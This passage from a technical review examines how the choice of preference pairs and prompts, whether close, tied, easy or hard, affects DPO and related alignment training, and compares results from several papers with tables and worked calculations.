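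Qi and colleagues also report that their method beats Selective DPO, but they trained Selective DPO on only 10% of the data, whereas Gao and colleagues used the easiest half. They describe Selective DPO as choosing pairs with large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty, while Gao and colleagues rank pairs by validation loss. At 10%, Qi and colleagues' version of Selective DPO did no better than random selection for DPO on any of the four datasets. This result is a reason not to keep only the very easiest pairs, but it doesn't test whether training on the easiest half is better than training on all of them.

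Selecting 10% of the pairs cuts computing time by less than 90%. On Skywork, scoring the pairs, selecting a tenth and training on them took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on all of them. Training on a tenth should take about 13 minutes, so most of the 83 minutes must have gone to computing margins for pairs that the method then discarded.

### Imitating the chosen response

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, agree that DPO handles close pairs badly. They split UltraFeedback into three levels of closeness, measured by the difference between the ratings a language model had given the two responses. When they trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each level, win rates fell as the difference shrank.

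They also tried pairs with identical ratings, where the choice of winner is arbitrary. After DPO on 2,000 such pairs, Llama's length-controlled win rate fell from 3.7% to between 2.7% and 2.9%, depending on whether both responses were good or both were bad. But Mistral-7B's rose from 2.4% to between 3.3% and 4.2%. So training on arbitrary labels for tied pairs doesn't always make a model worse.

Their method, MixDPO, has two stages. The model first trains with DPO on pairs whose ratings differ by at least 0.5, starting with the largest differences. It then trains on the remaining 7,387 pairs, about 12% of the dataset, by imitating the chosen response. The loss in this stage is the one from supervised fine-tuning:

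imitation loss = −average of log π(token), over the tokens of y⁺

This loss can only raise the chosen response's probability, so it avoids likelihood displacement. The table compares MixDPO with ordinary DPO, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. MT-Bench scores conversations from 0 to 10.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2 length-controlled win rate | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench |
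|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.17 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 5.1% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 5.14 |
| Mistral-7B, MixDPO | 7.7% | 6.7% | 10.2% | 5.55 |

MixDPO improved both AlpacaEval 2 scores for both models but lowered Llama's score on Arena-Hard. The comparison also isn't quite even, because Pang and colleagues took the ordinary DPO models from an earlier project and tuned the learning rate for MixDPO themselves.

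A fairer test kept the first stage the same and varied only what happened to the close pairs. Imitating the chosen responses from those pairs gave a higher length-controlled win rate than dropping the pairs or continuing with DPO, with little loss in raw win rate. Pang and colleagues say the imitation stage counteracts DPO's tendency to produce overly long answers. If so, imitating any set of reasonable answers might have the same effect, whether or not they came from close pairs.

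The obvious control would be to run the same DPO stage and then imitate 7,387 chosen responses from random or clear pairs. Pang and colleagues report no such run, but three of their other experiments come near it:

- They trained Llama to imitate every chosen response in the dataset, with no DPO stage. Its length-controlled win rate was 0.3%, lower than before training. Imitation is therefore no substitute for DPO, though it might still help after DPO.
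- They swapped the closest tenth of pairs with the next-closest tenth, so that DPO used the closest pairs and imitation used slightly clearer ones. The win rate was 8.7%, so the gain disappeared even though the amount of imitation was about the same. But the DPO stage had changed too, and DPO on the closest pairs could have done the damage.
- They raised the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 and 1.5, which sent 18,653 and then 30,653 pairs to the imitation stage. The win rate fell to 6.5% and 3.8%. More imitation was clearly not better, but each increase also took pairs away from DPO.

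The swap is the best evidence that the close pairs themselves matter, but it doesn't show whether the gain comes from keeping them out of DPO or from training the model to imitate them. The gain also depended on how Pang and colleagues measured closeness. When they ranked pairs by a reward model's margin instead of the original ratings, the win rate was 7.1%, below ordinary DPO, though that run also used a learning rate ten times smaller.

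Even if MixDPO clearly worked, the value of close comparisons would remain uncertain, because imitation doesn't use the rejected response. If two answers are equally good, as in the boiling-point pair, the model can copy either one. The method makes use of a dataset that someone has already paid for, but it gives no reason to buy more labels on close pairs, because a developer can find good answers to imitate without asking anyone to compare them.

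### Two models of a tie

The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie, so a dataset has to record a tie as a win for one of the two responses. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with two older models that include a tie as a third outcome. Let u be the reward of response A minus the reward of response B.

Rao and Kupper proposed the first model in 1967. They reasoned that a judge can't perceive a difference smaller than some threshold, which we can call α, and so declares a tie:

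P(A wins) = σ(u − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−u − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

Davidson's model, from 1970, keeps a property of the Bradley-Terry model that Rao and Kupper's loses, which is that A wins exp(u) times as often as B. It has a parameter ν that sets how common ties are:

P(A wins) = exp(u/2) / D

P(B wins) = exp(−u/2) / D

P(tie) = 2ν / D

where D = exp(u/2) + exp(−u/2) + 2ν. Setting α or ν to zero gives back the Bradley-Terry model in each case. Chen and colleagues chose α = log 3, about 1.1, and ν = 1, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. The predictions are then as follows.

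| Reward difference u | Bradley-Terry: A wins | Rao-Kupper: A wins / tie / B wins | Davidson: A wins / tie / B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 1 | 73% | 48% / 42% / 11% | 39% / 47% / 14% |
| 3 | 95% | 87% / 11% / 2% | 67% / 30% / 3% |

With ν = 1, Davidson's model gives the same probabilities as two independent judges who each follow the Bradley-Terry model with half the reward difference. A response wins if both judges choose it, and the result is a tie if they disagree. At u = 1, each judge picks A with probability σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62, so A wins with probability σ(0.5)² ≈ 0.39, as in the table.

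Suppose the form has no tie option, and annotators who would have reported a tie flip a coin instead. The recorded winner then follows the vote of one of the two judges, picked at random, while a label that allows ties would have given us both votes. Two independent votes carry twice the information of one, so under this model, allowing ties doubles the information each label gives about the reward difference, at every value of u.

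### What a tie label does in training

To use either model in DPO, Chen and colleagues replace u with the implicit margin m and minimise −log of the probability of the recorded outcome. The loss for a tie is lowest at m = 0, which is the right margin for two equivalent sentences. A single tie label on the boiling-point pair therefore moves the model towards the right margin, whereas a single forced choice would push it towards certainty that one sentence is better.

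The gradients show the same thing. At a margin of zero, ordinary DPO still pushes the two responses apart, while a tie label leaves the margin unchanged. At a margin of 2, ordinary DPO increases the margin further, with a weight of 0.12, while a tie label reduces it, with a weight of 0.67 in the Rao-Kupper version and 0.23 in the Davidson version.

Ordinary DPO can do something similar if the dataset includes the pair twice, once with each response as the chosen one. With ν = 1, the Davidson loss for a tie equals the sum of the losses on those two entries with the margin halved, apart from a constant. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the pair a correct label, which doesn't require a new preference model.

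### Translation and summaries

Chen and colleagues tested this on Chinese-to-English translation with a 7-billion-parameter model. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. For summaries of Reddit posts, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model and counted as tied the pair with the smallest implicit margin for each post.

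The table gives each method's best score across training runs with many values of β, and the KL divergence from the reference model at that score. It leaves out one DPO run that reached a BLEURT score of 67.7 by producing translations three times as long as they should have been.

| Training | Chinese-English BLEURT score | KL divergence | Summary win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 | 71.5% | 57.1 |
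| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 | 18.2 | 69.5% | 70.7 |
| Rao-Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 11.7 | 68.0% | 12.5 |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 13.3 | 71.5% | 54.1 |

Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO lowered the best score on both tasks, which supports the usual practice of dropping them. With a preference model that allows for ties (Davidson or Rao-Kupper), the same pairs did not lower translation scores, and the policy got the same score while staying much closer to the reference model. For summaries, these models had an advantage over DPO when policies were at similar distances from the reference model. At a KL divergence of 10 to 12.5, the win rate was 64% for DPO on clear pairs, 67% for Davidson and 68% for Rao-Kupper, each with a standard error of about 3 points because there were only 256 test summaries. On a French-English task with about 800 pairs of each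 kind, all four methods finished within 0.2 points of each other.

Chen and colleagues checked whether the tied summaries were really ties by reversing the label on each pair and running ordinary DPO again. The win rate rose from 58.6% to 60.9%, so the original labels carried little or no useful information about which summary was better.

Leaving ties out of training also led to large implicit margins on tied pairs, which these scores don't show. On tied translations that the models hadn't seen, DPO trained on clear pairs with β = 0.1 gave implicit margins with an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 13.2. A margin of 13 means a preference probability above 0.99999, so the model often assigned near-certain preferences to pairs with no better response. The standard deviation fell to 4.8 when ordinary DPO included the tied pairs, to 2.0 with Davidson and to 1.3 with Rao-Kupper. If researchers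 use implicit margins to find close pairs, a model trained only on clear pairs may therefore mislead them by giving those pairs large margins.

### Do the ties themselves help?

The Rao-Kupper version also changes the loss on clear pairs to −log σ(m − α), which is the Llama 2 loss with a fixed margin of about 1.1. The 2024 experiments didn't train the new losses on clear pairs alone, so some of the improvement could come from that change rather than from the ties.

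Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, provide evidence that it does. They independently developed nearly the same method, with α = 0.5, and trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The share of ties, pairs in which GPT-4 had given both responses the same score, ranged from 0% to 30% across the sets. In one tie, both responses say that Ninette de Valois was a dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet, and both score 8.5, but the standard dataset still labels one as preferred. Their method predicted preferences more accurately than DPO, but it also outperformed DPO on data with no ties.

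The later version of *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2025) reports better results than ordinary DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning. In conference slides, Chen explains that for the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the team treated any two solutions to a problem as a tie if the model had solved it correctly eight times out of eight. Labelling one correct solution as worse than another would teach the model to avoid correct reasoning, and Chen attributes the improvement to better preservation of correct answers. For translation, the team treated a pair as a tie if different quality measures ranked the two translations differently.

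Those translation pairs resemble the Moon pair more than the boiling-point pair because each response is better in some respect. The model can learn directly from a tie label that these differences cancel out, whereas it would need many forced choices to learn the same thing.

With α or ν fixed, both models predict the same share of ties for the Moon pair and the boiling-point pair, because the reward difference is zero in each. But annotators with a tie option would mostly use it for the boiling-point pair and hardly ever for the Moon pair, where each annotator firmly prefers one answer. A developer could still convert the five-to-five vote on the Moon pair into a tie, which would give the right average preference but hide the disagreement. None of these experiments used ties reported by people. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no substantial preference dataset contained them, and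 that annotation guidelines usually told people to pick a winner.

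## Experiments that explain why the results conflict

Gao and colleagues improved their models by dropping difficult pairs, while Qi and colleagues did well by training almost entirely on such pairs. Several teams have tested possible explanations for such conflicts. The competing selection rules may measure different margins and therefore pick different pairs. Close pairs may be poor training data even when every label is right. A pair may help one model and harm another. Some apparent effects of the pairs may also come from the prompts.

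### When the judge and the model disagree about what is close

Deng and colleagues found a weak correlation between explicit and implicit margins on UltraFeedback and on their other datasets. If both margins were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.2, only about 17% of the pairs in the lowest tenth by one margin would also be in the lowest tenth by the other, compared with 10% if the margins were unrelated. So a rule that keeps pairs with small implicit margins would mostly keep pairs that an outside judge doesn't find close, and its success would be weak evidence for training on pairs that the judge does find close.

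Huang and colleagues combine the two margins in a score they call alignment potential:

alignment potential = |explicit margin| − |implicit margin|

The idea comes from the exact solution to the RLHF objective. A perfectly trained policy would have implicit margins equal to the true reward differences, so the gap between the two shows how much the policy still has to learn. Here is the score for four made-up pairs:

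| | Implicit margin 0.5 | Implicit margin 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit margin 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Explicit margin 1 | 0.5 | −2.5 |

One rule keeps pairs with large explicit margins (the top row), and another keeps pairs with small implicit margins (the left column). Both rules keep the top left pair, where the judge's margin is large and the model's is still small. They conflict on the top right pair, where both margins are large, and the bottom left pair, where both are small. Alignment potential scores those two pairs low because the model's margin is already close to the judge's.

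The score can never exceed the explicit margin, so a pair whose responses the judge scores almost equally never ranks high. The boiling-point pair would score about zero. Alignment potential is therefore a rough way to look for ignorance rather than ambiguity, using the judge's confidence as the sign that there is something to learn.

The absolute values also protect against some bad labels. In one real pair, the reward model's margin was 6.2 in favour of the wrong answer, while the language model's was 5.5 in favour of the right one. Subtracting the signed margins gives 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average for that score, so the mislabelled pair would be among the first chosen. Subtracting absolute values, as alignment potential does, gives 0.7, which is below the average of about 1.3. When Huang and colleagues took the top tenth of the dataset by each score, GPT-4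 agreed with the labels notably more often on the pairs chosen by alignment potential. However, if the reward model is right and the language model is confidently wrong, the pair also gets a low score, even though the language model has a lot to learn from it.

There is a further complication in how they measured the implicit margin. They wanted to select pairs before any preference training, when DPO's implicit margins are all zero. They therefore borrowed the reward from SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model:

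SimPO reward = β log π(y) / (number of tokens in y)

A small margin by this measure means that the starting model assigns the two responses about the same likelihood per token. Unlike the margins used by Qi and colleagues, it does not reflect what a model has learned from preference data. The ranking also depends on β, which sets how much the implicit margin counts. As β approaches zero, the ranking depends only on the explicit margin, and as β grows very large, it becomes a ranking by small implicit margin.

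To test the score, the researchers selected 40% of the pairs, about 24,000, from datasets of responses to UltraFeedback prompts, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it on them with SimPO. On AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate, selecting by alignment potential beat random selection by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for the other. On Arena-Hard, it beat random selection by 4.7 and 7.1 points. It also beat both single-margin rules, including when the researchers changed the reward model or trained Gemma with DPO.

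The gains were more uneven when the models wrote new prompts themselves. Huang and colleagues added 10,000 pairs built on rewritten prompts, chosen either by explicit margin or by alignment potential. Compared with explicit margin, alignment potential raised Llama's length-controlled win rate by a further 2.9 points with DPO and 2.6 with SimPO, but Gemma's by only 0.6 and 0.1.

They also prove that choosing the pair with the largest gap can at least halve the number of training steps. The proof treats each response's score as a separate number that training can adjust. With the ideal learning rate, one update makes the difference between two responses' scores exactly right. For a prompt with k > 2 responses, an update on a random pair removes on average 1/k of the remaining squared error, and an update on the pair with the largest error removes at least 2/k. In a simulation with ten responses,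 random selection needed about six times as many steps.

However, the theorem supports ranking pairs by |true margin − implicit margin|, rather than by the alignment potential used in the experiments. Suppose two responses are exactly tied, but the model favours one by 4. The theorem's rule scores this pair 4, so training may start with it. Alignment potential scores it −4 and ranks it last. The rules differ because the proof assumes training on true preference probabilities, which can bring an overconfident model's margin on a tied pair back to zero, as the tie labels in the previous section do. So the theorem is compatible with training on close pairs if their labels record that they are close.

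### Close pairs with an oracle

All these margins come from imperfect judges, so a pair that looks close may also be mislabelled. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to separate difficulty from mislabelling by assuming access to an oracle reward model, which they treated as the truth. They measured difficulty by the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and compared easier pairs with harder ones in reward-model training, DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each by how it compares with the others.

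Easier pairs gave better results in all three, and the advantage was largest for small models. It persisted when the reward estimates were noisy, which matters because developers don't have an oracle. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the training compute.

Whether this result refutes the claim that close pairs hurt only through wrong labels depends on how the winners are chosen. If the response with the higher oracle reward always wins, no label is wrong and the claim is false. If the winner is drawn at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, many labels on close pairs favour the worse response, and noise could account for the whole result. *Finding the Sweet Spot* provides some evidence that close pairs hurt even when correctly labelled, because its labels always followed the reward model's scores and training on pairs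 with small gaps still did badly. But a different judge graded the trained models, so some of those labels may have been wrong by that judge's standards.

The stronger reading would be surprising in one way, because in theory close pairs are most useful when their labels are correct. Take the Moon pair, where one response has 3 more units of depth and 2 fewer of accuracy, and suppose we know that both weights are positive. From a label that is certain to be correct, we learn whether the weight of depth is more or less than two thirds of the weight of accuracy. We learn nothing from a pair where one response is better on both features, since any positive weights give the same winner. An ideal learner with an oracle would therefore ask about close pairs with a large feature contrast. The stronger reading could still hold if real datasets contain few such pairs among their near-duplicates, or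 if real training is far from ideal.

Small models may also fail to represent a feature that reward partly depends on, such as whether a proof has a gap. This would have the same effect as the judge's measurement errors described earlier, except that the error is in the model being trained. On a close pair, the features that the model does represent may favor the wrong response, which seldom happens on a clear pair. A correct label can then act as noise, mostly on close pairs and mostly for models that represent fewer features. This would explain why small models gained most from easy pairs, and why the best cut-off that Gao and colleagues found rose with model size.

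Pang and colleagues instead blame the DPO loss, specifically likelihood displacement. If the oracle result is right, that can't be the full explanation, because easy pairs were also better for training reward models, which output scores and have no response probabilities to displace.

If training on 20% of the data works as well as training on all of it, the other 80% added little but did not necessarily do harm. Keeping only the easiest fifth would also discard many fairly clear pairs along with the close ones, since Pang and colleagues found that only about half of UltraFeedback's pairs have ratings less than one point apart.

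### A pair that helps one model can harm another

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, question whether a pair has a fixed quality at all. Ideally, one would train a model with and without each pair and compare the results on held-out data, but for 5,000 pairs this means 5,001 training runs. An influence function estimates the effect from gradients:

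influence of a pair ≈ (average gradient of the loss on validation pairs) · (gradient of the loss on this pair)

A pair's influence is positive if a training step on it would lower the validation loss. A wrong label tends to push the model in the wrong direction and make the influence negative. The boiling-point pair produces almost no gradient, so its influence is near zero whichever label it gets.

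The researchers drew 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, with DPO for five passes over the data. After each pass, they ranked the training pairs by influence, divided them into thirds, and continued training on each third separately.

Training on pairs in the lowest third made the models worse. The test loss rose, and the average implicit margin on test pairs fell below zero, so the models came to favour the rejected responses. Zhang and colleagues think many of these pairs are noisy or ambiguous. Training on the middle third worked best; the test loss fell steadily and the margin rose.

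With the highest third, the average margin on test pairs kept rising, but the test loss fell at first and then rose. This can happen when a few margins become huge while most shrink. For example, four pairs with margins of 1 have an average loss of 0.31. If one margin grows to 10 and the other three fall to −0.5, the average margin rises to 2.1, but the average loss rises to 0.73. Zhang and colleagues interpret the pattern as overfitting to a narrow set of preferences, and therefore propose a truncated influence function, which keeps only pairs between a lower and an upper threshold.

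Computing influence for 5,000 pairs with the 1-billion-parameter model took almost ten hours on one data-centre GPU. The researchers found two faster substitutes. One is the signed implicit margin, which had a correlation of 0.67 with influence for Llama. The other is the difference between a pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a second model trained on the validation pairs. This difference had a correlation of 0.77 with influence for Qwen. Computing both measures takes about five minutes for the same pairs. The combination agreed with influence on 70 to 78% of the selected pairs, compared with 60 to 70% for either measure alone.

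Influence correlates with the implicit margin, so the pairs with the lowest signed margins, which Qi and colleagues keep, tend to have low influence, while those with the highest margins, which Gao and colleagues keep, tend to have high influence. If pairs in the middle are best, a rule that trains only on the lowest tenth and a rule that keeps everything up to the easiest pairs both miss some useful pairs, and either rule could look good or bad depending on the rest of the dataset.

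Selecting pairs with the combined measure raised win rates by an average of 13.58% over training on the full dataset, while using 50 to 64% of the pairs. That average covers several model families, benchmarks and training methods, so it is good evidence for removing the two extremes together. The evidence that the middle third is best is weaker, because it comes from two models of at most about a billion parameters, tested on 300 pairs with DPO loss as the measure of success. The validation pairs also come from the same dataset as the training pairs. If UltraFeedback's labels favour long answers, for example, a pair that teaches the model to write at length will have a high influence.

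The researchers report that some pairs helped one model and harmed the other. This is compatible with the close agreement that Deng and colleagues found between implicit margins from two models of different sizes, because two models can rank pairs in the same order and still benefit from different parts of the ranking. A pair just above the lower threshold for one model could fall just below the threshold for a model with less training. If so, a developer can use a smaller model to rank the pairs, but has to find the thresholds for the model that will be trained.

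### Preference variance is high when pairs are clear

Some researchers select prompts instead of pairs. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, recommend prompts with high preference variance. The name suggests prompts on which preferences are uncertain, but it means the opposite. To calculate it, one samples several responses to a prompt, scores them with a reward model, and converts every pair of scores into a preference probability p. Since each pair counts in both orders, the average p is always one half, and the variance is

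preference variance = average of (p − ½)²

Preference variance is zero if all the responses are equally good, and approaches its maximum of 0.25 if every pair has a near-certain winner. For each pair, (p − ½)² = ¼ − p(1 − p), so preference variance is 0.25 minus the average label variance. This rule therefore avoids high values of p(1 − p), the quantity that makes a close pair informative in the Fisher calculation.

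Guo and colleagues give an example of each extreme. A model answers "Are you an AI assistant?" in much the same way each time, but its response to "How to hack a computer?" might be anything from a refusal to instructions.

Preference variance depends on the rewards of all the responses, not just the gap between the best and worst. Five responses with rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a preference variance of 0.13. Four responses at 0 and one at 4 have the same gap, but a preference variance of only 0.09. Raising the outlier from 4 to 100 makes the gap 25 times as large but increases the preference variance only to 0.10. A single extreme score from the reward model therefore can't put a prompt at the top of the ranking.

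In the main experiments, the researchers trained on half the prompts at a time. For each prompt, they paired the highest-reward response with the lowest-reward one. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and prompts | Highest variance | Random half | Lowest variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
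| Mistral-7B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

High-variance prompts did best every time, beating a random half of the prompts by 0.2 to 3.4 points. They also beat prompts with the largest reward gap in all six comparisons on two other datasets, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. With a standard error of about 1.7 points, few of these differences are strong evidence alone, but they all favor high-variance prompts. The low-variance half was only slightly worse than a random half, so prompts whose responses are hard to separate seem to be weak training data rather than harmful.

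In a separate test, the researchers took the tenth of UltraFeedback's prompts with the highest preference variance and trained Llama on the dataset's original pairs for those prompts. The length-controlled win rate was 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset and 24.8% before training. On Arena-Hard the figures were 30.3%, 28.8% and 21.3%. The paper describes the original labels as human annotations, but UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4. The test also had no random tenth of the prompts for comparison. Because the researchers measured preference variance on newly sampled responses, the original pairs could be close or clear, so the results are better evidence about which prompts are useful than about which pairs are.

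The theory behind the method is weaker than the experiments. Guo and colleagues state that a prompt's DPO gradient can't exceed a constant times the cube root of its preference variance, which they calculate from the policy's own implicit rewards. At the first step of DPO, all implicit margins are zero, so this variance is zero for every prompt and the bound would require every gradient to be zero. But each recorded label has a gradient weight of 0.5 at that step, so the bound can't hold for ordinary DPO labels. A second version of the bound uses an outside reward model's scores, but adds an error term for the disagreement between those scores and the policy's implicit rewards, which is large at the start of training.

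Yu, Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, assume in *R.I.P* (2025) that poor prompts lead to bad and highly varied responses, so they filter prompts by the quality of the rejected response and the reward gap. According to a GPT-4 analysis in the paper, the filter removed noisy, ambiguous and unsafe prompts, as well as mislabeled pairs. It would probably also remove the question about hacking a computer, which Guo and colleagues use as an example of a high-variance prompt. The two methods are compatible if variation is useful when a prompt is clear and the worst response is still decent, but a warning sign when the prompt is so vague that the responses answer different questions. Reward spread alone can't distinguish these cases.

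### Difficult prompts

A prompt can also be difficult because the model answers it badly. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, measured the difficulty of each UltraFeedback prompt by the average reward of ten sampled responses, with a low average meaning a difficult prompt. A low average does not show how close the responses are in reward, because all ten may be equally bad or one may be much worse than the rest.

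They trained two models with DPO, each on pairs of its own best and worst responses out of five. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.2% with the hardest quarter of the prompts, and an average of 29.5% over three runs with equal numbers of easier prompts. For Mistral-7B-Instruct the figures were 26.0% and 28.6%. Training on only the easiest 30% of prompts gave better results than training on all of them:

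| Training prompts | Tulu, AlpacaEval 2 | Tulu, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34.4% | 38.8% | 29.2% | 21.2% |
| Random 30% | 33.5% | 34.1% | 27.9% | 20.2% |
| Easiest 30% | 38.9% | 40.1% | 31.4% | 23.1% |

The random subset did worse than the full set, so the gain doesn't come from shorter training. For Tulu, the researchers tried shares from 10% to 50% and found that 30% worked best. They tuned the share on AlpacaEval 2, which may slightly inflate the scores in that column.

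Xiao and colleagues tried to improve the chosen responses to hard prompts, since even the best of five answers might still be poor. They chose from 20 samples or took the chosen response from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Neither clearly improved on the ordinary method, and one run with the larger model's responses fell to 26.1%. They conclude that the model's capacity is the limit. But responses from another model differ from the trained model's own in style as well as quality, so that part of the test did not isolate the effect of quality.

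With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the difference nearly vanished, at 34.3% for hard prompts and 34.8% for easier ones. The researchers attribute this to greater capacity. But both Llama models have 8 billion parameters and the same pretraining, and they differ in their post-training. So a model may gain the capacity to use hard examples from more post-training, not just from more parameters.

Average reward is also an awkward measure of difficulty, because preference pairs compare responses to the same prompt and so don't train a reward model to give comparable scores across prompts. Still, it does seem to track difficulty, since it agreed with GPT-4o's sorting of 800 prompts into four difficulty levels more than 85% of the time. Many of the same prompts were also hard for different models. The rank correlation between two models was 0.68, and their hardest quarters, of roughly 15,000 prompts each,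 had more than 9,000 prompts in common.

Hard prompts can be the best ones under another training method. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) used GRPO on reasoning tasks and found that the hardest examples gave the largest gains, up to 47%, while easy examples gave the smallest. This seems to contradict the GRPO result of Wibisono and colleagues because the two papers use "hard" differently. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* uses it for problems that the model usually fails to solve, while Wibisono and colleagues use it for a small reward gap between two responses.

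A model trained with GRPO learns from a group of answers only when some score higher than others. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, all eight answers in a group will be correct in 66% of cases, and the model learns nothing from them. If it solves the problem 30% of the time, all eight answers get the same result in only 6% of cases. The harder problem therefore keeps producing groups with both right and wrong answers, and when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, it is clear which is better.

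## Experiments that choose pairs before they are labelled

The filtering experiments started from pairs that already had labels. Someone deciding which pairs to label has only a model's predictions to go on, and this is the setting where, according to active learning, uncertain comparisons are the most informative. Most of the experiments below use an AI judge instead of human annotators. Some rules that researchers call uncertainty-based actually choose pairs with large margins instead of close ones.

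### Early rules and awkward questions

Choosing queries by ensemble disagreement helped on most of the robotics and Atari tasks that Christiano and colleagues tried in 2017, but not on the summaries that Gleave and Irving tested later.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that selecting queries only for informativeness, measured for example by average entropy, can produce ones that people find hard to answer. Some are unnatural, such as a comparison between a very bad robot movement and an irrelevant one.

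The boiling-point pair is one of these, since it has maximum entropy but the annotator has no basis for choosing. Information gain (the BALD score) avoids such pairs because it is high only when the plausible models make confident predictions that conflict. If one of those models describes the annotator, the annotator will be confident too, so a question with high information gain will be easy for the person to answer even though the answer is hard for the model to predict.

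### Largest margins or smallest margins

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) tested pair selection for DPO with two models of about 800 million parameters. One completed film reviews in a positive tone, and the other summarised Reddit posts. In each round, the model wrote two responses to each of several thousand prompts, a rule picked 128 pairs, and GPT-4 labelled them. The researchers then retrained the model from its starting point on all the labels so far.

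One rule picked the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning those where the model spreads its probability over many different responses. Another picked the pairs with the largest absolute implicit margins, which the researchers call the pairs with the highest preference certainty. A third filtered prompts by entropy and then picked the pairs with the largest margins. The table gives average win rates over nine runs, judged by GPT-4, against reviews from the untrained model and summaries written by humans.

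| Task and number of labels | Random | Highest entropy | Largest margins | Entropy, then margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews, 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit summaries, 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Reddit summaries, 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

Choosing the pairs with the largest margins beat random choice by 1 to 6 points in these rows. After the first 128 labels, the rules performed equally well. This is expected because all implicit margins are zero before preference training starts.

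This rule picks the pairs on which the model is most certain, so its success isn't evidence for labelling close pairs. *CoAct* (2026) uses the rule as a baseline but wrongly describes it as choosing the pairs with the lowest certainty.

Muldrew and colleagues reasoned that some of the model's confident predictions would be wrong, and that DPO gives such mistakes the largest gradient weights. The selected batches did contain many confident mistakes. But confident predictions that are right get almost no weight. If the model is wrong on a third of the pairs with a margin of 4, their average weight is 0.34, compared with 0.5 for every pair with a margin of zero. The average exceeds 0.5 only if the model is wrong on more than half the pairs. The weight alone therefore probably doesn't explain the gain. The two responses in a large-margin pair may also differ more in their features, which would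 enlarge the other factor in the gradient.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, found the opposite ranking. They first trained Llama-3-8B with one round of DPO on 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback. The model then wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts. From each set of eight, they chose the pair with the smallest implicit margin, the pair with the largest, or the first two responses, which served as a random pair. A reward model called PairRM then labelled the chosen pair. On AlpacaEval 2, training on the smallest-margin pairs gave better results than training on random pairs, and training on the largest-margin pairs gave worse results.

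They also took one random pair per prompt and ranked all 20,000 pairs by margin. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the smallest margins to the other 15,000 improved the model a lot, but adding the 5,000 with the largest margins to the rest made it worse. Over three rounds of 5,000 labels each, choosing pairs with small margins kept improving the model, while choosing pairs at random helped for a round or two and then made it worse.

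The models' different starting points help reconcile the two results. Muldrew and colleagues started from models with no preference training and used at most 768 labels, so even the models' confident predictions were often wrong. Yang and colleagues started from a model that had already learned from thousands of pairs. They note this difference and suggest that training on large margins made their model overfit to pairs it was already confident about.

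It is less clear why the model was uncertain about the pairs with small margins. Before training on the new labels, it predicted PairRM's choice 54 to 55% of the time on these pairs and 61 to 63% of the time on pairs with large margins. A model could be near chance because the two responses are almost equally good, or because it hasn't yet learned what makes one better. The difference hardly matters when PairRM is the annotator, since its scores determine a winner even when the gap is tiny, but it would matter a lot with human annotators, whose labels on almost equally good responses would be close to random.

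### Exploring with plausible reward models

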